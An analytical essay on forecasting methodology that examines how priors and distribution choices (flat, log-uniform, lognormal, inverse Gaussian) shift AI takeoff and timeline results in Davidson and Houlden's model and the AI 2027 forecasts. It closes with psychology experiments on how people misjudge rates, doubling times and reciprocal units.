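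No other arrangement consistent with both published figures gives a flat f a chance noticeably above 74 percent. With a flat prior over the doubling time, the chance of three years in one year cannot fall below about 44 percent. For ten years in one year, the corresponding limits are about 13 and 28 percent. (All four limits are illustrative arithmetic on rounded results, and they assume that the program draws f independently of the other inputs.)

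The prior on f could therefore change the three-year result from somewhat less likely than not to fairly likely. It could also double the ten-year result, but it could not produce the tenfold differences of the simplified model.

### Reweighting the runs

Anyone with the saved runs can replace these limits with an estimate, without running the model again. The method is to give each run a weight equal to its probability under the new prior divided by its probability under the old one. A log-uniform prior on f has a density proportional to 1/f, so multiplying by f makes it flat. A prior that is flat over the doubling time has a density over f proportional to 1/f², so the weight is 1/f. The new probability of fast takeoff is

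sum of the weights of the runs with fast takeoff / sum of the weights of all runs.

Five runs of the constant-pace model might have speed-ups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The last three are above 6, so the unweighted chance of three years in one year is 60 percent. Weighting each run by its speed-up f raises the chance to 56/62, or 90 percent, and weighting by 1/f lowers it to 23 percent. With thousands of runs, the weighted figures would approach the exact values of 87 and 29 percent.

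In the full model, the modeller would apply the same weights to each run's actual outcome, so the result would already include the effects of r and the ceiling. This only requires a record of each run's speed-up and outcome. The code is public, so a modeller without the saved runs can generate new ones.

Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. A standard measure of the lost precision is the effective number of runs, which is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Weighting 10,000 runs by either f or 1/f gives the precision of about 6,400 equally weighted runs. Also reweighting r lowers this to about 4,600. These losses are modest because a log-uniform prior produces many draws near both ends of the range.

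A few runs can dominate the result when the new prior gives a lot of probability to values that were rare under the old one. Suppose the original prior on f was lognormal, with a median of 8 and 95 percent of its probability between 2 and 32, and the modeller wanted a flat prior from 2 to 100. Only about 50 of 10,000 runs would have a speed-up above 50, but they would carry half of the total weight. The result would then depend on which values of r and the ceiling happened to be drawn in those 50 runs, so it would be better to do new runs.

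Reweighting also cannot cover values outside the original range. Davidson and Houlden's program never draws a speed-up above 32, so their runs contain no information about a speed-up of 50.

### Changing two priors together

A modeller can change the priors on two independently drawn inputs by multiplying their weights. Making both f and r flat gives each run a weight of f × r, and both factors favour fast progress. Making f and 1/r flat gives a weight of f/r, so the change to f favours fast progress while the change to r favours slow progress.

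A slightly richer model shows the size of these effects. Keep r constant during each run, leave out the ceiling, and fix the returns to parallel labour (p) at the central value of 0.3. Each doubling then takes q times as long as the one before, where q = 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Six years of software progress is 24 doublings at the recent pace, so the speed-up needed to complete them in the first year is

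f = (q^24 − 1) / (4(q − 1)).

When r is 1, q is also 1 and the required speed-up is 6, as before. The required speed-up is 4.1 when r is 1.2 and 11.6 when r is 0.8. If r is below about 0.64, even a speed-up of 32 is too small, and if r is above about 2.6, the minimum speed-up of 2 is enough. The table gives the chance of three years of progress in the first year, with r between 0.4 and 3.6.

| | 1/r flat | r log-uniform | r flat |
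|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time flat | 25% | 47% | 70% |
| f log-uniform | 36% | 59% | 80% |
| f flat | 46% | 69% | 87% |

(These figures are again illustrative. They are for the first year after automation, whereas the published results are for the fastest year in each run.)

Changing both priors in the same direction moves the chance of fast takeoff from 59 percent to 25 or 87 percent. Changing them in opposite directions gives 46 or 70 percent, so the effects cancel only partly. The prior on r has the larger effect in this model. Changing it while f stays log-uniform moves the chance between 36 and 80 percent, whereas changing the prior on f moves it between 47 and 69 percent. A modeller who changes one prior at a time would miss the results of 25 and 87 percent.

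### The distance to the limits of software

The limit on software efficiency has little effect on the probability of a fast takeoff that covers three years of progress, but a large effect if it must cover ten. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient after full automation. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this range as 6 to 16 years of progress and draw the number of years from a uniform distribution.

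Each year of progress multiplies efficiency by ten, so a flat distribution over years is log-uniform over efficiency. A distribution flat over efficiency would put 90 percent of its probability between 10^15 and 10^16, and nobody has proposed using one. Whether the prior is flat over years or over their reciprocal matters less. The chance that the ceiling is more than ten years away is 60 percent if the prior is flat over years, 48 percent if log-uniform over years, and 36 percent if flat over their reciprocal.

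In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden listed ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in the human brain, such as better data and better learning algorithms. They added up the gains to between 4 and 12 orders of magnitude, then cut the upper figure to 10, partly because it seemed extremely high. In the discussion of the paper, Lukas Finnveden argued that the upper end was too low, and got 14 when he added up the same list.

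He also questioned whether such gains would be so extreme for arbitrarily advanced technology. The cost of transistors had fallen by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted picking a favourable example. Davidson and Houlden had also cited the lack of historical efficiency gains much above a hundredfold. But Finnveden pointed out that those measurements track how little computation developers need to reproduce an old level of performance, and that there may be more room to improve what a fixed amount of computation can achieve.

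Davidson accepted the correction to the sum and agreed that the historical argument was weaker than he had thought. He was less persuaded by the example of transistors, because they started out much worse than what evolution had produced. He roughly estimated that computation could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching a basic physical limit on conventional computing.

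He left the main results unchanged but also tested a wider range, raising the upper limit from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude above the brain. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly 10 percentage points from about 15 percent. That increase is about as much as a flat prior on f could add. If the 6 extra orders of magnitude extend the full range to 6 to 22 years, the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years away rises from 60 to 75 percent.

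Another commenter asked why the allowance for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm was 3- to 30-fold instead of 300-fold or 3 million-fold. Davidson replied that this item covered all improvements not listed elsewhere and was especially poorly grounded. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very large takeoffs more likely. The scale for this input is already reasonable, so the main problem is the choice of bounds.

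The written description also leaves the units of the ceiling unclear. A footnote converts each year of distance into four doublings, so the longest distance is 64 doublings. Software recently doubled four times a year and accounts for half of progress, so ten years of total progress would take 80 software doublings. Under the footnote's conversion, no run could reach ten years, yet 18 percent do. The code presumably uses a different conversion, which is a good reason to reweight its runs instead of rebuilding the model from the text.

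### Changes to the model's structure

Finnveden also examined what drives the ten-year result. When he removed the ceiling, the chance of ten years of progress in one year was about 60 percent, close to the chance that r is above 1. When he set r to its maximum of 3.6, it was again about 60 percent, close to the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years of progress away. When he drew r as usual but held it constant until software reached the ceiling, it was 33 percent, roughly the product of the chance that r is above 1 and the chance that the ceiling is that far away.

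The fall from 33 to 18 percent therefore comes from the structural assumption that r declines steadily on the way to the ceiling. This assumption lowers the result by more than a flat prior on f could raise it. Davidson endorsed the analysis but thought the model might still be too generous. If r starts at 4, a steady decline keeps it above 1 for three quarters of the distance to the ceiling, but in reality it could fall below 1 after a few orders of magnitude.

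Other changes have smaller effects. One variant accounts for the time needed to train each new generation of AI. When progress becomes twice as fast, training has to take half as long, so developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs. The probabilities were 57 percent for three years and 19 percent for ten, compared with 56 and 17 percent in matching model runs without this feature.

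The main version also holds computing power constant, which Davidson calls conservative. He estimated in the comments that if computing power kept growing at its current rate, it would directly add half a year of progress to each year, or about a full year counting its effect on software research. That could matter for runs just short of three years of progress, but would make little difference to most runs far from ten.

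A "gradual boost" variant starts before full automation. AI initially speeds up software progress by 10 percent, and the boost grows over five years to the value drawn for f. Davidson and Houlden use their higher range for r in this variant and raise the distance to the ceiling to between 9 and 19 years, because software is less advanced at the starting point. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 59 percent, almost the same as in the main version, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent.

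They attribute the increase to the more favourable inputs, and a rough check supports this. The new ranges raise the chance that r is above 1 from 58 to 74 percent. They also raise, from 60 to 90 percent, the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years away. Multiplied together, the two chances rise from 35 to 67 percent, nearly doubling, as the ten-year result did. Davidson considers this variant "probably the best one", although the paper's headline uses the lower figure.

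## Doubling-time distributions in published AI forecasts

The AI 2027 timelines forecast and its successor, the AI Futures Model, both start from a doubling time for AI ability. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and GATE, a later model from Epoch, instead use computing power and research to calculate how fast AI improves. The AI 2027 forecasters drew their doubling times from lognormal distributions. Critics objected to that choice and to the assumption that each doubling may be easier than the one before.

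### What each forecast samples

Besides extending METR's time horizons, Lifland and Jurkovic used a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scores. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that level and a superhuman coder, such as working in large codebases or without outside feedback. One of the gaps is in time horizon, and the time needed to close it depends on a separate doubling time for the period after AI matches the experts on RE-Bench.

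The forecast uses lognormal distributions for two doubling times. The current doubling time has an 80 percent interval from 2.5 to 9 months, and the later one from 0.5 to 18 months. The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of this interval's endpoints, so the median is 4.7 months for the current doubling time (the write-up rounds it to 4.5) and 3 months for the later one.

METR's data support the current doubling time, but there are no data on the later one. Lifland and Jurkovic lowered the later doubling time because the trend might have sped up by then, and because they expected their extrapolation to overshoot the skills they needed. They also widened its interval because RE-Bench differs from METR's other tasks. They combined these adjustments by intuition. The upper end of the later interval is 36 times its lower end, compared with 3.6 times for the current interval.

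In the AI Futures Model, the time horizon grows with effective compute instead of calendar time. If the next doubling of the horizon takes c orders of magnitude of effective compute, and effective compute grows by G orders of magnitude per year, the doubling time is c/G years. With c = 0.4 and G = 1, it is 4.8 months, and if G falls by half, it becomes 9.6 months. Lifland expects G to fall within a few years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then, because companies cannot keep expanding their spending and research staff at the present pace. A forecaster who states only a doubling time is therefore also assuming something about G. If c and G are independent and lognormal, the doubling time is lognormal too, but a uniform distribution over G does not produce a uniform distribution over doubling times.

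In early 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. This reduced the estimated doubling time by 18 to 27 percent and raised the implied growth rate by 22 to 38 percent.

Neither Davidson's model nor GATE takes a doubling time for AI ability as an input. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE takes the same approach as Davidson's model, and both estimate the computation needed to train human-level AI by comparison with the human brain. Uncertainty about the speed of progress comes from several inputs, including returns to research. With its median inputs, GATE gives 2034 as the arrival date for AI that can do almost everything.

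| Forecast | Input that sets the speed | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, current trend | Doubling time of the time horizon | Lognormal, 80% between 2.5 and 9 months |
| AI 2027, after RE-Bench | Doubling time of the time horizon | Lognormal, 80% between 0.5 and 18 months |
| AI Futures Model | Current doubling time, and how much easier or harder each doubling gets | Not named in the project's announcement |
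| Davidson's takeoff model | Growth of computing power and research, and returns to research | Not named in the AI Futures Project's summary |
| GATE | The same kinds of input as Davidson's model | Not named in the AI Futures Project's summary |

### The objection to the lognormal

Peter Johnson, whose criticisms led Lifland to revise the forecast in May 2025, objected to the lognormals in an online discussion. He argued that they greatly exaggerate the chance of very short doubling times and so make early dates look more likely. He preferred an inverse Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance, citing a 2015 paper in Stochastic Analysis and Applications.

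Lifland had not seen the paper and had trouble interpreting Johnson's plot. He asked an AI model to plot the lognormal for the current doubling time alongside an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The two curves looked very similar, though he said the AI might have made a mistake.

A mistake in Johnson's plot probably explains much of the confusion. His example was a lognormal with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 5.9. The formula he plotted gives the inverse Gaussian the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1.6, apparently because he entered the variance where the formula needs a different parameter, the shape. Under these two curves, the chance of a value below 1 is 16 percent for the lognormal and about 5 in a million for the inverse Gaussian. With a correct match, the inverse Gaussian gives 18 percent, slightly more than the lognormal. (These are recalculations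 from the formula in his plot.)

Johnson then limited his objection to the later doubling time, whose interval ran from 0.5 to 18 months. He calculated that the matching inverse Gaussian has a mean of 7.97 months and a shape of 1.315, and considered these values implausible for any real doubling process. He thought the distribution was so spread out that the uncertainty itself was producing the early dates. He compared this to increasing the noise in a stock market model and then concluding that some companies are about to soar.

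He also pointed out that the median doubling time falls from 4.7 months in the current distribution to 3 months in the later one, so typical progress gets faster, but the mean oddly rises from 5.4 to 8 months. The 10th percentile falls from 2.5 months to 0.5, so progress at that percentile becomes five times as fast.

### What an inverse Gaussian describes

An inverse Gaussian is the distribution of the time a noisy process with a steady upward drift takes to reach a given level. Suppose a quantity grows by g doublings per year on average but also moves up and down at random, and let s be the standard deviation of the random movement over one year, in doublings. The time T to complete one doubling then has the density

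√(λ / (2πT³)) × exp(−λ(T − m)² / (2m²T)),

where the mean m is 1/g and the shape λ is 1/s². The variance is m³/λ, so a larger shape means a narrower distribution. The density falls very quickly as T approaches zero, because completing a whole doubling almost at once would take an extraordinary run of upward noise.

According to Johnson's description of the 2015 paper, the mean divided by the shape parameter should be much less than 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, for the distribution to represent a doubling process reasonably. This means the random movement in the noisy process must be small compared with the drift. The ratio is 0.28 for the current doubling time, which easily meets the condition, and 6.1 for the later one, which does not.

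Converting the parameters back into a process shows how badly it fails. The later doubling time corresponds to average growth of 1.5 doublings per year, with random movement of 3 doublings per year. The time horizon would then end about three years in ten lower than it started. For the current doubling time, growth is 2.2 doublings per year with random movement of 0.8, and the horizon would fall in about one year in 400. (This is illustrative arithmetic on the two intervals.)

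Johnson is therefore right that the wider distribution cannot describe random variation around a steady trend. But Lifland and Jurkovic used it to express uncertainty about the trend itself, and that uncertainty has different consequences from random variation around a known trend.

Each run of the forecast draws one doubling time and bases all later doublings on it, so a run that draws a short doubling time stays fast. If doublings have constant length within a run, the standard deviation of the total time for ten doublings is 53 percent of the mean, the same as for one doubling. If the distribution of the current doubling time described only noise, each doubling would take a different amount of time, the fast and slow ones would partly cancel, and the standard deviation for ten doublings would be only 17 percent of the mean.

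There is no particular reason to use the inverse Gaussian for this second kind of uncertainty. A forecaster who estimates the drift by fitting a line might assign the growth rate a normal distribution, but the reciprocal of that rate would not follow an inverse Gaussian. Johnson at first told Lifland to set the argument aside until he had worked out whether it depended on the source of the uncertainty. He later added that he believed the argument was correct.

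### How the two distributions compare

Even if one accepts the inverse Gaussian, giving it the same mean and variance as the lognormal for the later doubling time supports Johnson's charge only for extremely fast growth. This comparison again relies on illustrative calculations.

| Doubling time | Growth rate, doublings per year | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 months | Above 120 | 0.75% | 0.03% |
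| Below 0.25 months | Above 48 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Below 0.5 months | Above 24 | 10% | 12% |
| Below 1 month | Above 12 | 22% | 29% |
| Below 3 months | Above 4 | 50% | 59% |

The lognormal gives more than twenty times as much probability as the inverse Gaussian to doubling times below 0.1 months, or about three days. The two distributions give equal probability to doubling times below about 0.35 months. For cutoffs above that, the inverse Gaussian gives the higher probability of a doubling time below the cutoff, and its median is 2.1 months, compared with 3 months for the lognormal.

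Replacing a lognormal distribution over doubling times with an inverse Gaussian of equal mean and variance does not change the mean growth rate, whatever the interval. If the doubling time T has mean m and variance v, the mean of 1/T is (1 + v/m²)/m for both distributions, which in this case is 10.6 doublings per year.

The extreme tail also has little effect on the forecast date. With Lifland's median inputs, closing the time-horizon gap takes five doublings, from tasks of about 2.7 hours to tasks of about 89 hours. Five doublings take two weeks at 0.1 months each and under two months at 0.35 months each. Raising every doubling time below 0.35 months to that value would therefore delay the affected runs by a few weeks at most. The median times for the other gaps add up to about two years, before any speed-up from AI.

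The change in the median matters more, and it works in the opposite direction from what Johnson expected. Five doublings take 15 months at the lognormal's median and about 10.5 months at the inverse Gaussian's. For the current doubling time, both distributions have a median of 4.7 months, so Lifland was right that the curves were similar.

Johnson's objection is stronger as a criticism of the distribution's width than of its family. He noted that narrowing the inverse Gaussian while keeping the same mean would raise the median and give much later dates. For example, setting the shape parameter equal to the mean raises the median doubling time to 5.4 months, so five doublings take 27 months. The chance of a doubling time below one month falls to about 1 percent. A narrower lognormal would have a similar effect, so the later dates come from claiming to know more about the future trend rather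 than from the choice of family.

He thought the model gave too much probability to superhuman coders having already arrived or being about to arrive. He wrote that he would trust the model more if its distribution had a similar median but fewer very fast cases, and that he would therefore give more credence to a superhuman coder before 2030.

### Doublings that get easier

A larger dispute concerned whether the doubling time changes within a run. Lifland assigned a 45 percent probability to a constant doubling time, 45 percent to one that shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling, and 10 percent to one that grows. Jurkovic's figures were 50, 40 and 10 percent. In all three cases the model then adds the effect of AI speeding up research, so progress accelerates even in runs that assume a constant doubling time.

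If the first doubling takes T months and each one takes 10 percent less time than the last, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, this approaches 10T. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The physicist and blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that the time horizon therefore becomes infinite on a date that does not depend on the starting horizon or the target. The table shows how little either matters compared with a constant doubling time. (The durations are illustrative and leave out AI's effect on research.)

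| Start and target | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 250 hours | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 250 hours | 45.8 | 206 months | 45 months |

The first two targets are Jurkovic's and Lifland's central guesses. They differ by a factor of 80, which delays the forecast arrival by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. A reader tried the 15-nanosecond start in the published program. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

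The AI 2027 forecasters replied that this test changes only the starting horizon when it should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons get longer, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds should have a much longer doubling time than one with a horizon of 15 minutes. This answers the objection, but extending the 10 percent rule backwards gives a first doubling of about 16 years and a total of about 160 years to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. Lifland acknowledged that the rule does not exactly match his beliefs and that it is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

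His main argument for ever-easier doublings is that AI will eventually outperform the best humans at essentially every task. It would then succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. He thinks it would be strange for growth to stay exponential until just before then and then suddenly shoot up.

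A related argument is that getting from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge, while getting from 100-year to 500-year tasks depends more on planning and noticing mistakes. These skills help throughout a task and across many different tasks, so someone who could do a 100-year task would already have most of what they need for a 500-year task.

titotal doubted that this applies to language models, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might complete a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job needs someone with experience. He also found it unreasonable for the horizon to become infinite, since people could accomplish a great deal given an unlimited number of years. The disagreement partly depends on definitions. The forecasters define a task's length by how long people take to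 do it, so an infinite horizon means only that AI can reliably do whatever people can do.

In one of their original arguments, Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and that correcting for this would make growth look more like an accelerating curve. titotal showed that a shrinking delay makes progress between releases look faster than it was, so the correction would make recent growth look slower. The forecasters later marked the argument as mistaken.

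METR's time-horizon data do not determine which growth curve is correct. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both fitted almost equally well. One used the rule of ever-easier doublings and gave an infinite horizon by 2030. The other accelerated more gently and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. He had 11 data points, and agreed with METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential.

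In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said that if he is right, AI's success rate should start to decline less steeply as tasks get longer, because AI will improve at long tasks in particular. AI currently succeeds at most very short tasks and fails at most very long ones. He said the decline did not seem to be getting less steep yet.

He nevertheless raised the weight on ever-easier doublings from 45 percent to about 90 percent in the AI Futures Model. How quickly they get easier varies widely between runs. In some runs, each doubling takes 99 percent as much progress as the last, which he told AXRP makes little practical difference. To choose the rate, he wrote down how hard various increases in horizon seemed to him, without checking what his answers implied for the model. He also gave some weight to fitting past data.

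If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after T/α. The forecast therefore also depends on whether the prior is flat over α or over 1/α. Suppose T is 4.5 months and the forecaster thinks α lies between 5 and 20 percent. The median time until the horizon becomes infinite is 36 months if the prior is flat over α, which has a median of 12.5 percent, and 56 months if it is flat over 1/α, which has a median of 12.5. Lifland and Jurkovic initially fixed α at 10 percent, so their forecast left out uncertainty about α.

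### The effect of structure and the effect of shape

Both forecasts include runs that change one part of the model and keep the rest fixed. Lifland's runs are from his May 2025 revision, which moved his median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029.

| Change to the model | Effect on the central date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Constant instead of ever-easier doublings, AI Futures Model | 5 years later | AI Futures Project |
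| The same change, AI 2027's time-horizon method | 20 months later | AI Futures Project |
| No speed-up of research by AI, AI 2027's benchmarks method | 4 years later | titotal |
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research, time-horizon method | 13 months later | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| Ever-easier doublings more likely to start at longer horizons, time-horizon method | 5 months later | Lifland and Jurkovic |
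| Uncertainty about how much easier each doubling gets, both methods | 1 month later | Lifland and Jurkovic |

Lifland warns that his figures are accurate only to a month or two, because each comes from 5,000 runs. A programming error had a larger effect than several of these choices. The program overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and correcting it later added about nine months to the median. After all the corrections, the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

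None of the published runs tries a different family of distributions for the doubling time. titotal mostly set the lognormal sampling aside, said this was not an endorsement, and encouraged the forecasters to examine its effect. In a rough comparison for the five doublings after RE-Bench, which ignores changes in the doubling time and AI's effect on research, the lognormal gives a median of 15 months and the matched inverse Gaussian about 10.5. This difference of four or five months is much smaller than the effect of removing ever-easier doublings or AI's help with research.

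The difference would be much bigger with flat priors. If 0.5 and 18 months are hard limits, a flat prior over the doubling time has a median of 9.25 months, at which five doublings take 46 months. A flat prior over the growth rate has a median of 12.3 doublings per year, at which five doublings take about 5 months. This gap of more than three years is comparable to the largest structural effects in the table. Johnson and Lifland's disagreement was much smaller because both of the distributions they compared allow for very fast and very slow growth.

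For the current doubling time, the same test over ten doublings gives a median of 58 months with a flat prior over doubling times, 47 with the lognormal, and 39 with a flat prior over growth rates. The interval is narrower, but the medians from the two flat priors still differ by 19 months because there are more doublings. In the full model, the gap would be smaller in runs where AI speeds up research or doublings get easier.

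The current doubling time can also matter about as much as the model's structure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found that replacing doublings that get progressively easier with constant ones moved his date for the full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about 4 months seen in recent models, the date was 2030, one year later than with his usual settings.

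Kokotajlo prefers ever-easier doublings on theoretical grounds, but he does not take the recent speed-up as evidence for them. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at about the same time, even though there is no reason to expect infinite scores on those. He suspects that progress sped up because, from 2024, companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training computation, so if he is right, the doubling time should lengthen again towards its long-run average.

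## Experiments on how people judge rates and times

Lifland and Jurkovic had no data for one of the two doubling times in their AI 2027 forecast, so they set it by intuition. The unit a forecaster thinks in may affect an intuitive estimate. A consistent forecaster would give equivalent answers for a doubling time and a growth rate.

Psychologists have studied how people handle other reciprocal pairs, such as miles per gallon and gallons per mile, and how they judge exponential growth described in different ways. None of these experiments tested AI forecasts. The researchers gave people exact numbers and asked for a calculation or a choice, whereas a forecaster has to say how likely different values are. The results therefore show which conversions people get wrong, but not how a person's prior changes with the unit.

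### Miles per gallon

In 2008, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll reported three experiments on fuel efficiency. In the first, 77 college students ranked five car replacements by how much fuel each would save over 10,000 miles. Replacing a car that gets 18 miles per gallon with one that gets 28 saves 198 gallons, the most of the five. Going from 34 to 50 saves only 94 gallons, but the students gave it the best average rank. Sixty percent of them ranked all five replacements by the difference in miles per gallon, and 1 percent ranked them by the fuel saved.

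The second experiment asked 74 students how much they would pay for more efficient versions of a car. The difference in miles per gallon best explained the prices given by 62 percent of the students, and the actual savings best explained those given by 15 percent.

In the third experiment, people chose whether a town should replace 100 cars that get 15 miles per gallon with cars that get 19, or 100 cars that get 34 with cars that get 44. The first option saves about twice as much fuel. Of the 78 people who saw only miles per gallon, 25 percent chose it. Of the 93 who also saw each car's consumption in gallons per 100 miles, 64 percent did.

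Growth rates correspond to miles per gallon, and doubling times to gallons per mile. A forecaster who made the students' mistake would expect an increase from 3 to 4 doublings per year to bring an arrival date forward as much as an increase from 1 to 2. But the first increase shortens each doubling by only one month, while the second shortens it by six.

Whether doubling times are the better unit depends on the purpose. All three experiments asked about the fuel needed for a fixed distance, which gallons per mile gives directly. If Larrick and Soll had asked how far each car could go on a full tank, miles per gallon would have been the easier unit.

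### Time saved by going faster

People make a similar mistake with speed and travel time. *Decisions among time saving options* (Svenson, 2008) found that people choosing between two increases in speed tend to compare the ratios of new speed to old. In one of the problems, described in *We're useless at choosing between time-saving options* (Jarrett, 2008), most participants thought that driving 100 km at 130 km/h instead of 60 would save more time than driving it at 50 instead of 30. The first change saves 54 minutes and the second saves 80.

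Svenson found the same error in decisions about clinics. Most participants thought that raising the number of patients each doctor treats per day from 7 to 16 would free more doctors than raising it from 4 to 8. In a clinic with 112 patients a day, the first change would free 9 doctors and the second 14.

Judging by ratios gives the wrong answer for AI timelines too. An increase from 1 to 1.5 doublings per year and an increase from 3 to 4.5 are both 50%, but the first shortens the doubling time by 4 months and the second by only 1.3 months.

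In the experiment closest to research productivity, reported in *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014) told 29 psychology students that a factory production line had improved from 40 to 60 units per month of labour. They asked how fast a second line, starting at 80, would have to become to save the same amount of labour. The correct answer is 240 units, but the students' average answer was 107, between the 100 given by adding the same 20 units and the 120 given by the same 50% increase. Twelve students described using ratios and ten described using differences, so people differ in which steps they treat as equal.

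Svenson and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the mistake, each with 31 new students. They asked one group for the first line's saving beforehand, which barely helped, as the average answer to this problem rose only to 111. The other group first estimated the savings from two successive improvements to a single line, an exercise that shows that later increases in speed save less. Their average answer was 172, and their average error over all ten problems was about a third lower than the original group's, but most of their average answers were still biased in the same direction.

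Experiencing the time directly does not remove the bias. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, had 12 people drive a route in a simulator at a set speed, then drive it again fast enough to save exactly three minutes. When the set speed was 30 km/h, they needed to average 36 km/h but drove at about 46 and saved 6.1 minutes. When it was 100 km/h, they needed to average 121 km/h but drove at 114 and saved 2.2 minutes. In both cases they thought they had saved between three and four minutes.

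Peer and Gamliel (2013), in *Pace yourself*, tested whether adding the reciprocal unit helps. Half the participants saw an ordinary speedometer, and the other half saw one that also showed pace, the number of minutes needed to cover 10 miles or 10 km. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to some of the questions.

| Question | Participants | Speed only | Speed and pace |
|---|---|---|---|
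| Time saved over 20 miles, starting from 20 mph | 91 US drivers | 24% | 43% |
| Time saved over 20 miles, starting from 50 mph | 91 US drivers | 14% | 28% |
| Speed needed to cover 10 miles in a given time | 68 US drivers | 49% | 80% |
| Time saved over 20 km, starting from 40 km/h | 112 Israeli students | 25% | 43% |
| Time saved over 100 km, starting from 100 km/h | 112 Israeli students | 54% | 74% |

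Pace helped on all of these questions, but in three of the five rows most answers were still wrong. The researchers also excluded 13 to 28 percent of participants from these figures for inconsistent answers, such as saying a trip would take longer at a higher speed. The extra numbers also led nine people in the pace group to give the times for 10 miles, which they could read off the dial, when the question was about a 30-mile trip.

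These results support showing experts both units when asking them to forecast how long something in AI will take. For example, "2 doublings per year" could appear next to "6 months per doubling". Peer and Gamliel did not ask how far a driver would get in a fixed time, which is the equivalent of asking how much AI progress will happen in a year.

### Exponential growth as a percentage or a doubling time

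People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, even when they know the rate. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested whether the way growth is described affects this error. In March 2020, during Switzerland's first coronavirus lockdown, 459 students from outside science and engineering agreed not to use calculators and answered questions about a country with 974 infections.

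Some students read that infections grew by 26 percent a day, and others that they doubled every 3 days, which is almost exactly the same speed. With countermeasures, growth would slow to 9 percent a day, or a doubling every 8 days. Half of each group estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days, and the other half estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

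| Question | Correct answer | Daily percentage | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | About 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | About 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | About 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
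| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Doubling times reduced the share of biased answers on every question, although the differences for cases avoided and days gained were not statistically significant. Asking about time instead of cases usually had a larger effect. When participants were given a doubling time and asked about time, the median answer was correct in all three instances.

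The experiment compared doubling times with daily percentages, so it does not show that AI forecasters should think in doubling times rather than growth rates. No group saw growth described in doublings per day, a unit in which 26 percent a day is about one third of a doubling per day. Someone who reads "one third of a doubling per day" can work out that 30 days bring ten doublings as easily as someone who reads "doubles every 3 days". Much of the advantage of doubling times may come from counting in doublings, which avoids compounding a percentage 30 times.

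The experiment is therefore better evidence against stating AI progress as a percentage or a yearly factor than against Sevilla's preference for growth rates. Forecasters can also use computers to do the compounding. The bias matters more when they judge for themselves whether an assumption's consequences are plausible. A forecaster who underestimates what a growth rate implies over ten years may accept a rate she would reject if she saw the result.

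*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reanalyses the answers of the 227 students who had estimated numbers of cases, so it is not an independent replication. It compares each student's estimate of the cases avoided with the difference between the same student's answers for fast and slow growth. The two are equal if the student is consistent. Among students who estimated the cases avoided first, the fitted ratio of the two was 0.37 with daily percentages and 0.14 with doubling times. Among those who answered the two growth questions first, it was 0.69 and 0.81 respectively.

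Students given doubling times were thus more accurate about each speed of growth but still inconsistent about the effect of a change in speed. Similarly, in forecasts where AI speeds up AI research, an expert who directly guesses how much difference the speed-up would make may contradict her own views about progress with and without it. Asking for the two speeds and calculating the difference would be safer.

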